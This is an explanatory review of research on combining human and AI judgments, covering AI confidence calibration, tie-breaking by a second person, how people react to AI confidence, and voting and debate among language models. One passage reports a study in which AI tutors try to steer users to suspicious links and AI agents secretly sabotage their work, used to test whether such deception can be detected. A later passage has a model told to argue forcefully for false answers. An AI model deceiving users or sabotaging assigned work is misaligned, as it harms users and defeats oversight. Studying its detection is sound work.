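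A less accurate AI also led to better results when people made the final decision themselves. In one experiment, 110 participants judged which color of dot was most common. The group assisted by an AI that was right 66% of the time but had uninformative confidence reached 67% accuracy. Accuracy was 78% in the group whose AI was right only 55% of the time but had confidence that almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC 0.99).

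### A second person instead of a formula

These methods all need a record of past answers. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, which needs neither a record nor anyone's confidence. If the first person and the AI disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This always gives the same answer as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but doesn't need the second person when the first person and the AI agree.

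The ten datasets included diagnosing skin lesions and growths found in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the teams, using answers that people had given without AI help to form every possible pair for each case. Across all the datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice.

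The drawback is that this takes a second person's time. The table covers five of the datasets, and its last column shows how many extra human judgments it took to get one more right answer.

| Task | Gain over AI advice | Cases needing a second person | Extra judgments per extra right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 points | 49% | 7 |
| Criminal rearrest | 5.8 points | 38% | 7 |
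| Skin cancer (larger dataset) | 3.3 points | 33% | 10 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 points | 20% | 9 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 0.3 points | 30% | 110 |

Nine extra judgments might be worth collecting for one more correct diagnosis, but 110 is a lot for one more correctly classified beer review, and that gain could easily be due to chance.

The tie-breaker's accuracy also matters. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the least accurate third did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the top third than with AI advice. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, people of every level did 1 to 3 points worse than with AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first diagnosis and call on senior doctors only to settle disagreements.

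*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, found that the procedure was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of humans and required 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. A statistical model might reduce costs further by estimating whether another opinion is worth its cost. Kelly and colleagues developed such a model in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (2025). It substantially reduced the cost of consulting experts while keeping accuracy high.

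Outperforming people who receive AI advice is easier than outperforming the AI alone. The tie-break procedure overrules the AI when both people disagree with it, so it helps only if they are right more often than the AI in those cases. With independent errors and two options, this happens only if the square of one person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. For people who are right 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and the square is about 5.4 to 1, so the procedure beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than 84.5% of the time.

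The hotel reviews were far outside this range. People could hardly tell real reviews from fake ones (51% right), while the AI was right 87% of the time. If their errors were independent, the tie-break procedure would score about 70%. The largest gain in the table therefore comes from a task on which the team should have just followed the AI. On the same task, people who saw the AI's verdict and a statement of its accuracy scored 6 points higher than the procedure.

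### When confidence doesn't reveal the AI's errors

Confidence helped far less in a broader test by Xu and colleagues than it did on BrainBench. They compared 420 people without specialist knowledge with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The main comparison covered 952 questions from eight sources, including science exams, long texts and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, and the AI's 68.9%.

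The researchers tried several rules for choosing between the two answers. The simplest used the AI's answer if its confidence reached a threshold and the human answer otherwise. A stricter rule used the human answer only if the AI's confidence was below the threshold and the people were at least as confident as the AI. The researchers set the thresholds using a separate set of questions. The best rules were only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, or about four more right answers. The study had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so it can't show whether the gain was real.

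The accuracy gap limited what any rule could achieve. Human answers could correct the AI on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have scored about 78%. The actual rules achieved roughly a twentieth of the possible gain over the AI alone, and used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of the questions.

The human answers were also little help where the AI was unsure. On 122 test questions with especially low AI confidence, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the people's majority answer 35.2%. They got some different questions right, so a rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 53.3%. The best threshold rule scored only 41.8%.

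Confidence was least useful for detecting deception. In one task, people and the AI read conversations in which an AI tutor might be trying to make a user click a suspicious link. In another, they read records of an AI agent that might be secretly sabotaging its assigned work. Xu and colleagues calculated the AI's confidence in 19 ways and tested 20 recalibrated versions. On the deception tasks, the AUCs were all close to 0.5, which is chance level. On the sabotage records, the AI remained highly confident even though it was wrong about 40% of the time.

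These were also among the tasks where a good rule could have helped most. On the tutor conversations, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% against 81.7%). People were better at catching social manipulation, while the AI was better at catching technical threats. The AI's confidence did not indicate which kind of case it was judging.

The best measures had a much higher AUC, about 0.8, on a low-confidence set of 191 questions from all eight sources, but some of this may reflect differences between the sources. In the test portion of that set, the AI got none of the hardest exam questions right but 62.5% of those about long texts. A confidence measure that was lower for the exam than for the texts would therefore have a high AUC, even if it couldn't separate right from wrong answers within either source. The researchers fitted most thresholds separately for each source, so differences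 between sources couldn't help the rules that used those thresholds.

The researchers also applied confidence to parts of a question. GPT-5-mini split each low-confidence question into about nine subtasks, got human help on those where its confidence was below 80%, and combined the results into a final answer. This raised the accuracy of the human-assisted answers on long texts from 37.5% to 62.5%, which only matched the AI alone. On the deception tasks, all 17 answers were wrong. The subtasks covered the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none involved checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

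People with relevant expertise might have added more, particularly on the science exams. The neuroscientists in the BrainBench test were specialists whose accuracy was close to the models', whereas Xu's participants were 19 points less accurate than the AI.

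## What people do when shown an AI's confidence

In most everyday uses of AI, nobody fits a formula for weighting the AI's answer, so its weight depends on how a person interprets the AI's confidence. This interpretation can change with the task, experience and how sure the person already feels.

### High confidence on wrong answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. Its suggestions were still useful, because people in a pilot study got only about 26% right.

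The script also set the confidence labels. On eight puzzles, the labels showed high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. On seven, the labels were reversed, and the remaining five showed medium confidence. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with accurate labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues call the second set miscalibrated, but its labels were reversed, which is worse than being somewhat too high or too low. In the first set, every right suggestion had a higher confidence label than every wrong one, and in the second set this order was flipped. The 18-point gap therefore shows the harm from reversed labels. An AI that gives its confidence as 90% when it should be 80% might do far less damage.

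The reversed labels led to two kinds of error. Some participants gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion made with high confidence, and others kept a wrong answer because the right suggestion came with low confidence. The researchers' index for keeping a wrong answer is above 1 when people keep it more often than they correct it. This index was 6.29 when the right suggestion had low confidence and 0.54 when it had high confidence. The index for giving up a right answer was also higher with reversed labels (0.46 against 0.14), but it stayed below 1, so most people who were right kept their answer. Since most first answers were probably wrong, ignoring good advice likely reduced accuracy more than accepting bad advice did.

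On the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, taking "high" to mean right and "low" to mean wrong would have been correct eight times, barely better than chance. People relied on the labels anyway. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, by 2.48 to 1.87 on a four-point scale. Whether the label matched the correctness of the answer made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

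All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the two sets contained different puzzles. Part of the gap in accuracy may come from differences between the puzzles.

### Exaggerating a good adviser's confidence

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this one. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) exaggerated the confidence of roughly calibrated advice and found that people made better decisions.

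Participants dated paintings, identified American cities in photographs, looked for sarcasm in online comments, and guessed people's incomes from census data. Each question had two options. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own marker.

In a first round of data collection, people adjusted their response only about half the time. The researchers used these data to train a model that predicts whether a person will react to a piece of advice and, if so, how far they will move. They then searched for the display that would make these simulated people most accurate. If L is the log-odds of the adviser's confidence in its answer, the display shows the confidence whose log-odds are

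αL + β,

where α and β are constants that the search chooses. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, 90% appears as 96%, and nothing appears below 73%. The search settled on a large β, which suggests that people do little with advice until its confidence reaches a certain level.

This kind of exaggeration doesn't change the recommended answer or the ranking of answers by confidence. Although the displayed numbers are wrong, they separate correct answers from incorrect ones as well as the originals do, unlike the reversed labels on the logic puzzles.

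The researchers then tested the display on about 50 new American participants for each task, showing half of them the original confidence and half the exaggerated confidence. Exaggerating the confidence improved accuracy on nearly every task. With British participants, it added 8.5 percentage points for the paintings and 1.7 for the cities.

A simple formula shows why this can work. Suppose a person is right with probability H and the AI with probability A. If the person switches to the AI's answer in a share s of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, their final accuracy is

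H + s(A − H).

Someone who is right 65% of the time and has an adviser who is right 90% of the time will reach 77.5% accuracy by switching to the adviser's answer in half of their disagreements, and 80% by switching in 60% of them. If the adviser is right only 55% of the time, the same increase in switching lowers accuracy from 60% to 59%. In the experiment, the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people alone had been right 64% to 73% of the time, so almost anything that made people rely more on the advice would have helped. The gains were larger on the two tasks with the more accurate advice, as the formula predicts.

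This early result comes from small groups of about 25 people per display on each task. The "AI" answer was the average of earlier participants' answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts, and their participants never learned whether individual answers were right, so they had no chance to notice the exaggeration. The researchers acknowledge that the display can mislead users and say the method isn't ready for practical use.

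### Calibrating the AI relative to its user

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, try to explain this result without appealing to exaggeration. They argue that an AI's confidence should be calibrated relative to the user's confidence as well as to the facts.

Their theory assumes that a user never becomes less willing to answer yes when either the AI's confidence in "yes" or the user's own rises and the other doesn't fall. They prove that even a perfectly calibrated AI can keep every such user from making the best decisions.

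The table below adapts a small example from the proof to X-rays, with numbers added. A doctor and an AI system each estimate the chance of a fracture. The six combinations of estimates are equally common, and each cell gives the share of X-rays that actually show a fracture.

| Doctor's estimate | AI reports 40% | AI reports 50% | AI reports 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | – | – |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | – |
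| 60% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Both members are calibrated, but in the middle column, the chance of a fracture falls from 80% to 20% when the doctor's estimate rises from 50% to 60%. The best policy answers "fracture" in that column when the estimate is 50% and "no fracture" when it is 60%, and it is right on 80% of all the X-rays. To follow it, a doctor would have to switch from yes to no as they became more suspicious of a fracture, which nobody would do without seeing the table. The best policy that avoids such reversals is right only 70% of the time.

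Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence aligned with the user's if the true chance of "yes" never falls when either the AI's or the user's confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. With perfect alignment, a user who treats higher confidence as stronger evidence for "yes" can reach the best possible decisions. Small violations of alignment make decisions worse by at most a proportionally small amount.

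One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the table, the AI would then report 20% or 80% for every X-ray, and the doctor could simply follow it. Unlike exaggeration, this keeps the numbers accurate. However, the system has to get the user's confidence before it displays its own, and it needs enough past cases at every level.

They looked for evidence in data that Vodrahalli's group had collected on the same four tasks. People given advice did better than the advice alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

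In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could guess again. For every confidence level, one pile held somewhat more red cards than the AI's confidence implied and another somewhat fewer, so the AI was exactly calibrated overall.

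The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, piles with extra red cards looked less red than they were, and piles with fewer red cards looked redder than they were, so the players' own impressions led them to correct the AI's number in the wrong direction. When their first guess was not the best one available, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the least aligned group. But the cards they had seen were also less misleading, which may account for some of the difference.

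A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its players saw the same kind of misleading cards as the least aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's confidence for each level of player confidence. This reduced the largest violation of alignment from 20 points to 12, and players made the best final guess about 2 points more often. So alignment seems to matter, but adjusting the AI's confidence to improve it has so far produced only a small gain.

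### Learning to read a misleading signal

If people could learn what an AI's confidence really means, its designers would have less reason to adjust it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each to learn this. On each trial, participants watched moving colored dots for one second, saw which color an AI judged most common and how confident it was, said whether they thought the AI was right, and immediately found out if it was. The colors were equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence.

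The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. In the standard group, answers above 50% confidence were mostly right. In the overconfident group, the cut-off was about 75%, and in the underconfident group about 25%. In the last group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

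| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people handled the overconfident and underconfident AIs as well as the standard one, but they found the reversed AI much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of people in the reversed group were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

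Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w ln(c/(1 − c)).

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. Adapting to an overconfident or underconfident AI mostly requires changing b. By the last trial, the average person in the group with the overconfident AI treated a stated 50% as about 13%, while the average person in the group with the underconfident AI treated it as about 92%.

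To use a reversed signal, people have to learn a negative w, but they start out believing that higher confidence means a better answer. Those who learned the pattern reached an average w of −2.15, while the rest ended close to zero. The rest had therefore stopped trusting the AI's confidence but hadn't worked out that they could use it in reverse.

The conditions were favorable for learning from experience because feedback was immediate, the pattern never changed, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A doctor, by contrast, may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Experience would also have helped little with the logic puzzles, where the labels fitted the answers only about half the time.

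### Changes in people's own confidence

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, and then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. The participants were right about 64% of the time throughout.

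People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer when they went back to working alone. This happened whether the AI gave advice, made a joint decision with the person under the most-confident rule, or decided by itself while the person watched. Human partners' confidence converges in a similar way, but here only the person's confidence could change.

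Moving toward the AI's confidence took most participants' own confidence further from their true success rate, because in the middle stage 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but still less confident than the AI. More confident people were slightly more accurate before the AI appeared (a correlation of 0.17), but afterward there was no detectable relation. Under the most-confident rule, teams with worse-calibrated people were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.43 between the person's calibration error and the team's accuracy.

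Feedback on each answer weakened the effect, and people who received feedback showed no clear lasting change. But every participant worked with the same AI, so the experiment can't show how much their confidence would have changed without an AI.

If people adopt an AI's level of confidence, an underconfident AI might make overconfident people better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices, who estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practiced first with the correct answers and then with an image classifier's predictions, and finally took a test with neither.

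The researchers told participants the classifier's accuracy, which was 94%. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% because it had learned from human probability judgments. Another group saw a calibrated version, which gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the cells. A third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the people who saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average gap between their stated probabilities and the actual results fell by 4.6 percentage points. The novices were right about 70% of the time but had been giving extreme probabilities on almost half of the cells. The calibrated display showed confidence that suited a 94% accurate classifier but was too high for the novices to imitate. The group that saw the overcautious probabilities became more cautious in general but didn't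 learn which cells deserved more doubt, since their ability to tell the two types apart improved no more than in the other groups.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped Vodrahalli's participants to use good advice, but understating it helped these novices to judge their own ability. The best display for a person's later judgment may therefore be the opposite of the one that improves the current decision. Neither display shows users how reliable the AI is. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* argues that a system should keep its calibrated probability available, label any altered version and state its purpose. It didn't test whether an altered display still works once people know it is altered.

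### Confident accusations

People don't always follow an AI more when it is more confident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read personal stories about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines. They saw a fictitious lie detector's verdict on each story, on a 100-point scale from certain lie to certain truth, then gave their own rating on the same scale. The researchers told half of them that the detector was 54% accurate and the other half that it was 89% accurate, and its verdicts were correct at those rates.

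People rated stories an average of 19 points more truthful than the detector did when its verdict was "lie", but only 5 points less truthful when its verdict was "truth". The more confident a "lie" verdict was, the further people's ratings were from it, whereas their distance from "truth" verdicts didn't grow with confidence. A preference for moderate ratings could explain some of the distance from confident "lie" verdicts, but it would apply equally to confident "truth" verdicts.

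With the accurate detector, people's ratings ranked a true story above a lie 76% of the time, while the detector's own ratings did so 90% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it. With the inaccurate detector, the figures were 57% for people and 54% for the detector, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The detector's confidence was random, so its verdicts were as accurate when it was "indecisive" as when it was "very confident". Ignoring its confidence therefore didn't make people less accurate, but overruling its verdicts did.

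Loconte and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants tended to think they were better at spotting lies than the detector, and those most convinced of this departed from it further. People also generally assume that others are honest, and a false accusation has social consequences. The second reason is more speculative, because nothing happened to the people who wrote the stories and the participants earned nothing for being right.

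### How these results fit together

The formula H + s(A − H) explains much of the apparent conflict over miscalibrated confidence. Exaggerating an adviser's confidence raises s, the share of disagreements in which people switch, across all questions, so it helps whenever the adviser is more accurate than the people being advised. The reversed labels on the logic puzzles raised s where the AI was always wrong (A = 0) and lowered it where the AI was always right (A = 1). People who discounted the accurate lie detector's accusations kept s low, even though A was 89% and people are usually close to chance at detecting lies.

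The lie-detection study also shows that confidence raises s more in some tasks than in others. Someone solving a puzzle has little reason to resist a confident suggestion, especially if they know they are guessing. But people may want evidence before they call a stranger a liar, which a higher confidence number doesn't provide.

The benefit of exaggerating an AI's confidence may shrink as users learn to discount it. When Li and Steyvers gave users immediate feedback, this took fewer than 50 trials. Without feedback, users may keep trusting the exaggerated numbers, and their own confidence may rise to match.

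When people answer a question before seeing the AI's answer, as in the tie-breaking procedure, the AI's answer can't influence theirs. But seeing how confident the AI was on earlier questions can still affect their confidence. The participants studied by Li and colleagues had seen this, even though they always recorded their own answer and confidence first on each question.

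## Voting and debate among AI models

When AI models answer as a team, software can enter one model's confidence into a formula or show it to the other models, so no person has to interpret it. The result depends on how well the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, how often the models make the same mistake, and how they respond to one another.

### How informative the confidence is

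Small language models often report nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A confidence-weighted vote among such models gives each vote nearly equal weight, so it is practically a majority vote.

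Stronger models differ a lot in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one wasn't the best calibrated. Several had reasonable accuracy but worse Brier scores than someone who guesses at random and honestly reports 25% confidence. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser's 0.1875.

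A model's stated confidence can be informative even on unsolved problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The AUC was 0.714, which means that if you pick one conjecture the model settled and one it didn't at random, there is about a 71% chance that it had given the settled one a higher probability. This is a fairly hard test, because the model had already left out the problems it expected to fail on.

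Long tasks make confidence harder to use. Lin and colleagues followed four models working as agents for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over the whole task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

### Copies that make the same mistake

The simplest AI team is one model answering the same question several times. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, measured how much such answers vary in two small models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Out of five answers to a question, an average of only 1.45 were distinct for Qwen and 1.92 for Llama. All five were wrong on 21% of the questions for Qwen and 26% for Llama. If each answer had an independent 25% chance of being wrong, all five would be wrong on only about one question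 in a thousand.

When the researchers raised Qwen's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1.0 to 1.2, the number of different answers stayed about the same and accuracy fell slightly. The model mostly varied its wording and reasoning, and sometimes gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean.

Different models should share fewer errors than copies of one model, but they still share many. Ai and colleagues found thousands of exam questions on which at least two of four models chose the same wrong option.

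### Weighting the votes

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, giving A six times and B four times. A majority vote picks A. Now suppose the model reports 60% confidence each time it answers A and 80% each time it answers B. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of its stated confidence gives A a total of 2.43 and B a total of 5.55, so the weighted vote picks B.

Weighting votes by confidence can improve on a majority vote only if the model's confidence differs between answers to the same question. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that, because researchers usually calculate it by comparing answers to different questions. A model might report 90% for every answer to an easy question and 60% for every answer to a hard one. Its confidence would have a good AUC, but the weights would never change the outcome of a vote.

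Different models use the confidence scale differently, which makes their stated confidence hard to compare. ReConcile, a 2024 method by Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal, was an early attempt to address this. Several different language models discuss a question and then hold a confidence-weighted vote. Models tend to report high confidence, so ReConcile first converts the reported numbers into weights that are further apart. Suppose one model gives an answer with 100% confidence and two others give a different answer with 80%. With raw confidence as weights, the two win by 1.6 to 1. If the conversion turned 100% into a weight of 1 and 80% into 0.4, the single model would win by 1 to 0.8.

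A fixed conversion like this treats all models alike, so it doesn't distinguish a model that is nearly always right when it reports 100% confidence from one that routinely reports 100%.

In tests, weighting votes by confidence has not always improved on a majority vote. In Luo and colleagues' tests of WALLA, confidence weights performed between 2.1 percentage points worse and 7.5 points better than equal weights. They did not improve the results of the council of models in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*.

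### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A majority vote on the last round's answers usually decides the result. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions and tried nine versions of debate, which differed in who read whose answers and in the number of rounds.

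| Model | One copy | Best version of debate | Majority vote on first answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The best debates were more accurate than a single copy of a model, but a vote without debate was more accurate still. The difference was largest on arithmetic, where a vote among the Qwen copies was right 99% of the time. When the copies debated and each read all the others' answers, accuracy was 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

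Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which debate consists only of counting answers. For example, each of five agents might start with an urn holding 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it has a 60% chance of being right. It then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each.

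If k of the five answers are right, the urn now has 6 + k right balls out of 15. The agent's chance of being right next time rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five are right, and falls to 6/15, or 40%, if all five are wrong. On average three are right, which gives 9/15, the same 60% the agent started with. The process is a martingale, meaning that in every round the expected next value equals the current value.

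A vote does better than 60% because it combines separate draws. The majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time if they vote before any debate, and 67.5% of the time if they vote after one round. Debate slightly lowers the figure because all the agents have added the same balls, so an unlucky first round affects every later vote.

The theorem requires each agent to listen to others that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. A weak agent can improve by listening to stronger ones. But Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for the group as a whole when its members differ.

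The agents in the mathematical model never examine an argument, though debate is supposed to let them do so. The theorem therefore shows only that exchanging answers isn't enough, and experiments are needed to find out whether models gain from one another's reasons. In Choi and colleagues' data, the copies' average accuracy stayed mostly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts, though Qwen's fell from 49% to 41% on formal logic.

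They also tested giving right answers an advantage. When agents that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate, Qwen's accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, but this method requires knowing the right answer. A practical substitute, in which agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers, raised accuracy after two rounds to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

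### Logic puzzles, where arguments can be checked

Debate can help a great deal when a model can check the reasons it reads. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles about players who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. A team of models had to work out each player's type from the players' statements. Each model first solved the whole puzzle alone, then the team discussed the players one at a time.

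| Players in the puzzle | Solved before debate | Solved after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 17% | 69% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% |

The "before" column is already a majority vote, so these gains can't come from voting. A stronger model broke ties at the end, which may have contributed, but the individual agents also improved, from 35% to 77% on the smallest puzzles. Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than the debate, because the agents went through each puzzle again player by player. A single model given the same number of steps would be a useful comparison.

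The agents still had trouble escaping a wrong majority. An agent that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When an agent was in a wrong majority, two of the stronger models corrected themselves much less often, Gemini 2.5 Flash 34% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams.

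In a statistical analysis of 745 results, showing the agents one another's confidence was associated with a gain of 2.3 percentage points (standard error 1.7), so the effect could easily be zero. Either the confidence numbers weren't informative or the models didn't use them effectively.

### Weighting a debate by confidence

Zhu and colleagues tried to solve both problems. Their theory builds on Choi's urn model, but each answer adds a fraction of a ball equal to its confidence. If right answers come with more confidence than wrong ones, support for the right answer grows on average.

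Take the same five agents, each starting with 6 right balls and 4 wrong ones. The table shows their average chance of being right after one round, for three patterns of confidence:

| Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Average chance of being right after one round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 63.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 56.4% |

The last row is inferred from the update rule; Zhu and colleagues do not state it. When all answers have equal confidence, the average stays the same. However the five answers split, raising the confidence of the right ones adds more right balls and improves the agents' chances, while raising the confidence of the wrong ones lowers those chances.

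According to Zhu and colleagues' theorem, drift is upward whenever confidence is positively correlated with being right. One step in their proof is weak because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. A slight positive correlation may not be enough if confidence varies widely among the right answers. The conclusion holds when the correlation is strong, as in the second row of the table.

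The correlation between confidence and accuracy can also differ from question to question. For people, it is negative on questions that most of them get wrong. If the same is true of models, confidence-weighted debate will raise accuracy on most questions but push the agents further toward the wrong answer on these. The correlation could also weaken or reverse if agents inflate their confidence to get their answers selected.

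### Training models to report and use confidence

Because small models' stated confidence is so uninformative, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama to improve it. The models stated their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers first taught them to match this number to how often their repeated answers agreed. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, with the logarithmic scoring rule as the reward. They had to use hard questions, which the models got right about half the time. On easier questions, the models were so often right with a confidence of 10 that they had little to learn from.

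This raised Llama's AUC on hard questions from 0.64 to 0.76 and Qwen's from 0.58 to 0.75, with almost no change in accuracy. Agreement among repeated answers still had a higher AUC, about 0.85 for both models.

The next stage taught the models to use one another's confidence. Each model read a set of answers with confidence ratings and wrote a revised answer. It earned a reward for being right and a smaller one for accurate confidence. At first the models learned to ignore the others and output only an answer. The researchers countered this by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", which encourages models to mention the others' arguments, though not necessarily to weigh them.

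The results varied widely between sets of questions:

| Model and questions | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Debate after confidence training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, academic knowledge (MMLU) | 76.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| Qwen, school science (ARC-Challenge) | 88.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Llama, academic knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
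| Llama, likely continuations of a text (HellaSwag) | 68.6% | 66.7% | 68.5% |

Training improved debate in every row of the table, but the gain over a simple vote ranged from zero to about 6 points. The paper reports no margins of error, so the half-point gain for Qwen on MMLU may be due to chance. The 6-point gain for Llama came on a test where random guessing scores 25%.

Some of the improvement came from teaching the models to pick the best answer from a set, which was also part of the training. A control version kept this teaching but left out the confidence reward. On GPQA, Llama reached 35.0% with the control and 35.2% with the matching version that included the reward. Across all eight sets of results, the confidence reward added an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

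Both of those versions started from a more varied set of first answers. The researchers sampled ten answers and kept five, choosing as many different ones as possible. With this method, at least one of Qwen's five answers was right on 91% of questions, up from 79%. Without any training, debates that started this way beat a majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, but they lost by more than 2 points on the full MMLU with both models. Choosing for variety discards information about which answer was most common, which is likely a drawback.

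In a debate that Zhu and colleagues print in full, confidence had little to do with the outcome. Five agents were asked which phase the Moon is in when it sets at noon. Two said waning crescent, two said full and one gave the correct answer, third quarter. All five rated their confidence at 2 or 3 out of 10. One of the agents that had said full then switched to third quarter, calling the argument for it "particularly strong", and raised its confidence to 8. The urn model can't explain a switch to the answer with the least support. However, the agent's new explanation was muddled, so it may have become confident in the right answer more by luck than by understanding.

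### Forceful arguments for false answers

Arguments can also lead a model away from the right answer. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, while another, told to show no doubt, forcefully defended a false one. A third copy read both arguments in random order and judged which was right. When asked whether sharks can get cancer, which they can, the persuasive copy replied, "Absolutely not. Sharks possess a unique immune system."

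All five models tested, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence. To measure how serious these errors were, Agarwal and Khanna calculated the share of the judge's total confidence that went to wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge makes three wrong decisions with a confidence of 0.9 and seven right ones with a confidence of 0.6. The ordinary error rate is 30%, but the weighted rate is 2.7/(2.7 + 4.2), or 39%. A weighted rate above the ordinary one means that the judge is more confident when it is wrong, and a confidence-weighted debate then moves toward the wrong answer.

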